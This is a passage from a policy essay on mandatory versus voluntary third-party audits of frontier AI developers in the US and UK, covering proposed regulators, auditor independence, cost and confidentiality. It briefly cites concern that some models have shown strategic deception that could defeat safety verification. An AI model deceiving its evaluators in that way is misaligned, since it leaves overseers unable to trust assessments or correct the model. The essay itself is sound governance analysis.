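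The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that combining these roles leaves no outside party to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

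The research centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on fees from AI developers. They would be less independent of the government, because the Department of Defense sponsors the centres that the proposal names and also includes the NSA. The centres could catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to tell their sponsor that an entire standard was badly designed. Congress could reduce that problem by having the centres report to it as well.

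EO 14409's test also covers only cyber capabilities. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues more broadly that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing and of how the United States governs new risks.

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, calls for a full system of regulation. It praises AISI but points out that AISI is not a regulator. Developers can decline to give AISI early access to a model or information about an incident, and nobody has to act if AISI and the developer disagree about whether the model is safe. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session in October at which the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then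 representatives of four developers, and then AISI.

The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of independent verification, compulsory incident reporting and any power to halt a deployment. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposes a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of a developer's claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or ban a release. A material change to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks were acceptable.

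A separate regulator would let AISI concentrate on the science, and a developer's researchers may talk more openly to people who can't fine the company. AISI's findings would also reach someone with the power to act on them. That matters because companies have no adequate public response on record for 86% of the significant-risk findings in the Belfer Center's study.

British law would have less influence over foreign developers than American law has, since most leading developers are in the United States and China. The committee acknowledges this and calls for work towards an international agreement. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in November 2027 on safeguards that include checks by independent experts. For now he has asked developers to be transparent and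 offered them AISI's help, so AISI depends on their cooperation.

### Arguments over compulsory audits

Opponents of compulsory audits can reasonably argue that the science isn't ready. Elizabeth Rough of the House of Commons Library notes in *AI safety* (2026) that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* reports a debate over whether to delay creating a dedicated regulator while standards and scientific understanding are at an early stage, perhaps giving ministers interim powers. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* raises the question of whether anyone can verify the safety of models that have shown signs of strategic deception.

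This objection is strong against a law that would make auditors certify a model as safe. It is much weaker against a law that would make auditors check whether a developer ran the tests it described, acted on alerts and followed its own framework. Those checks depend mostly on records and interviews, and they would be worth making even if nobody could measure a model's inclinations. A law could require these checks now and add tests of the model as methods improve.

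The shortage of auditors is harder to solve quickly. If a law required thorough audits tomorrow, developers might turn to large consulting firms that have plenty of staff but little experience of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme and partnerships between organisations with different skills. Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field some time to grow. Guaranteed demand may also help, since few people will train as auditors if the work depends on developers choosing to hire them.

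An audit would be a small expense for the largest companies. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models during its investigation, which is 0.08% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's strictest duties begin. That figure excludes salaries, and a full audit would cost more, but the total would still be small relative to their revenue. Delay could be a much bigger problem for them. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days, roughly a third of the time between OpenAI's last two flagship releases. Auditors who already know the company's systems could work faster, which is one reason to prefer embedded assessments to a new team for each release. Both the expense and the delay would be harder on a startup, so the revenue threshold is worth keeping.

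A bad audit may also be worse than none if it persuades customers and officials to stop asking questions. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. In California, the protection from lawsuits that comes with an audit could make this worse by giving developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

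Having the state assign auditors would address the problem most directly, because developers could still pay but an auditor would not lose its next job over a harsh report. The state would have to choose competently and resist political pressure, which is easier if it publishes its reasons for each assignment. Stating the level of assurance prominently would also help, because readers would know whether an auditor had tested one product or examined the entire company.

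Developers also legitimately worry about their trade secrets, since an auditor who sees a training method could take what they learn to a competitor. But the proposal points out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. AI auditors could likewise inspect the most sensitive material on site, under a confidentiality agreement. The public would receive a summary, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The regulator's copy matters because a developer can remove material from the public version, as OpenAI did with METR's report.

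The best argument for voluntary oversight is that companies may share better information when they cooperate by choice than when the law forces them to. AISI tests models without any legal right to access them, and OpenAI invited METR back twice. A company facing penalties might let its lawyers decide what each employee could say. Voluntary arrangements can also change within weeks, while a legislature may take years to correct a badly written rule.

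Trump took the objection further in a post quoted by Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), writing that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. Safety would then depend on one person's judgement, and the president would still need reliable information about the models.

Voluntary oversight is weakest where it is most needed, because a developer with something to hide can refuse an assessment, and a cooperative one can withdraw if the assessment threatens a release. Some developers agree that rules are needed. According to IBTimes UK, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed legislation that includes testing, auditing and independent evaluators, though an established company may find such rules easier to comply with than a new competitor would.

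Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring an AAL-1 audit of every large developer and leaving deeper access to negotiation at first. Developers that already cooperate would lose little. Companies that now refuse outside assessment would have to accept it, and regulators would learn from the voluntary arrangements which kinds of access were worth requiring next.
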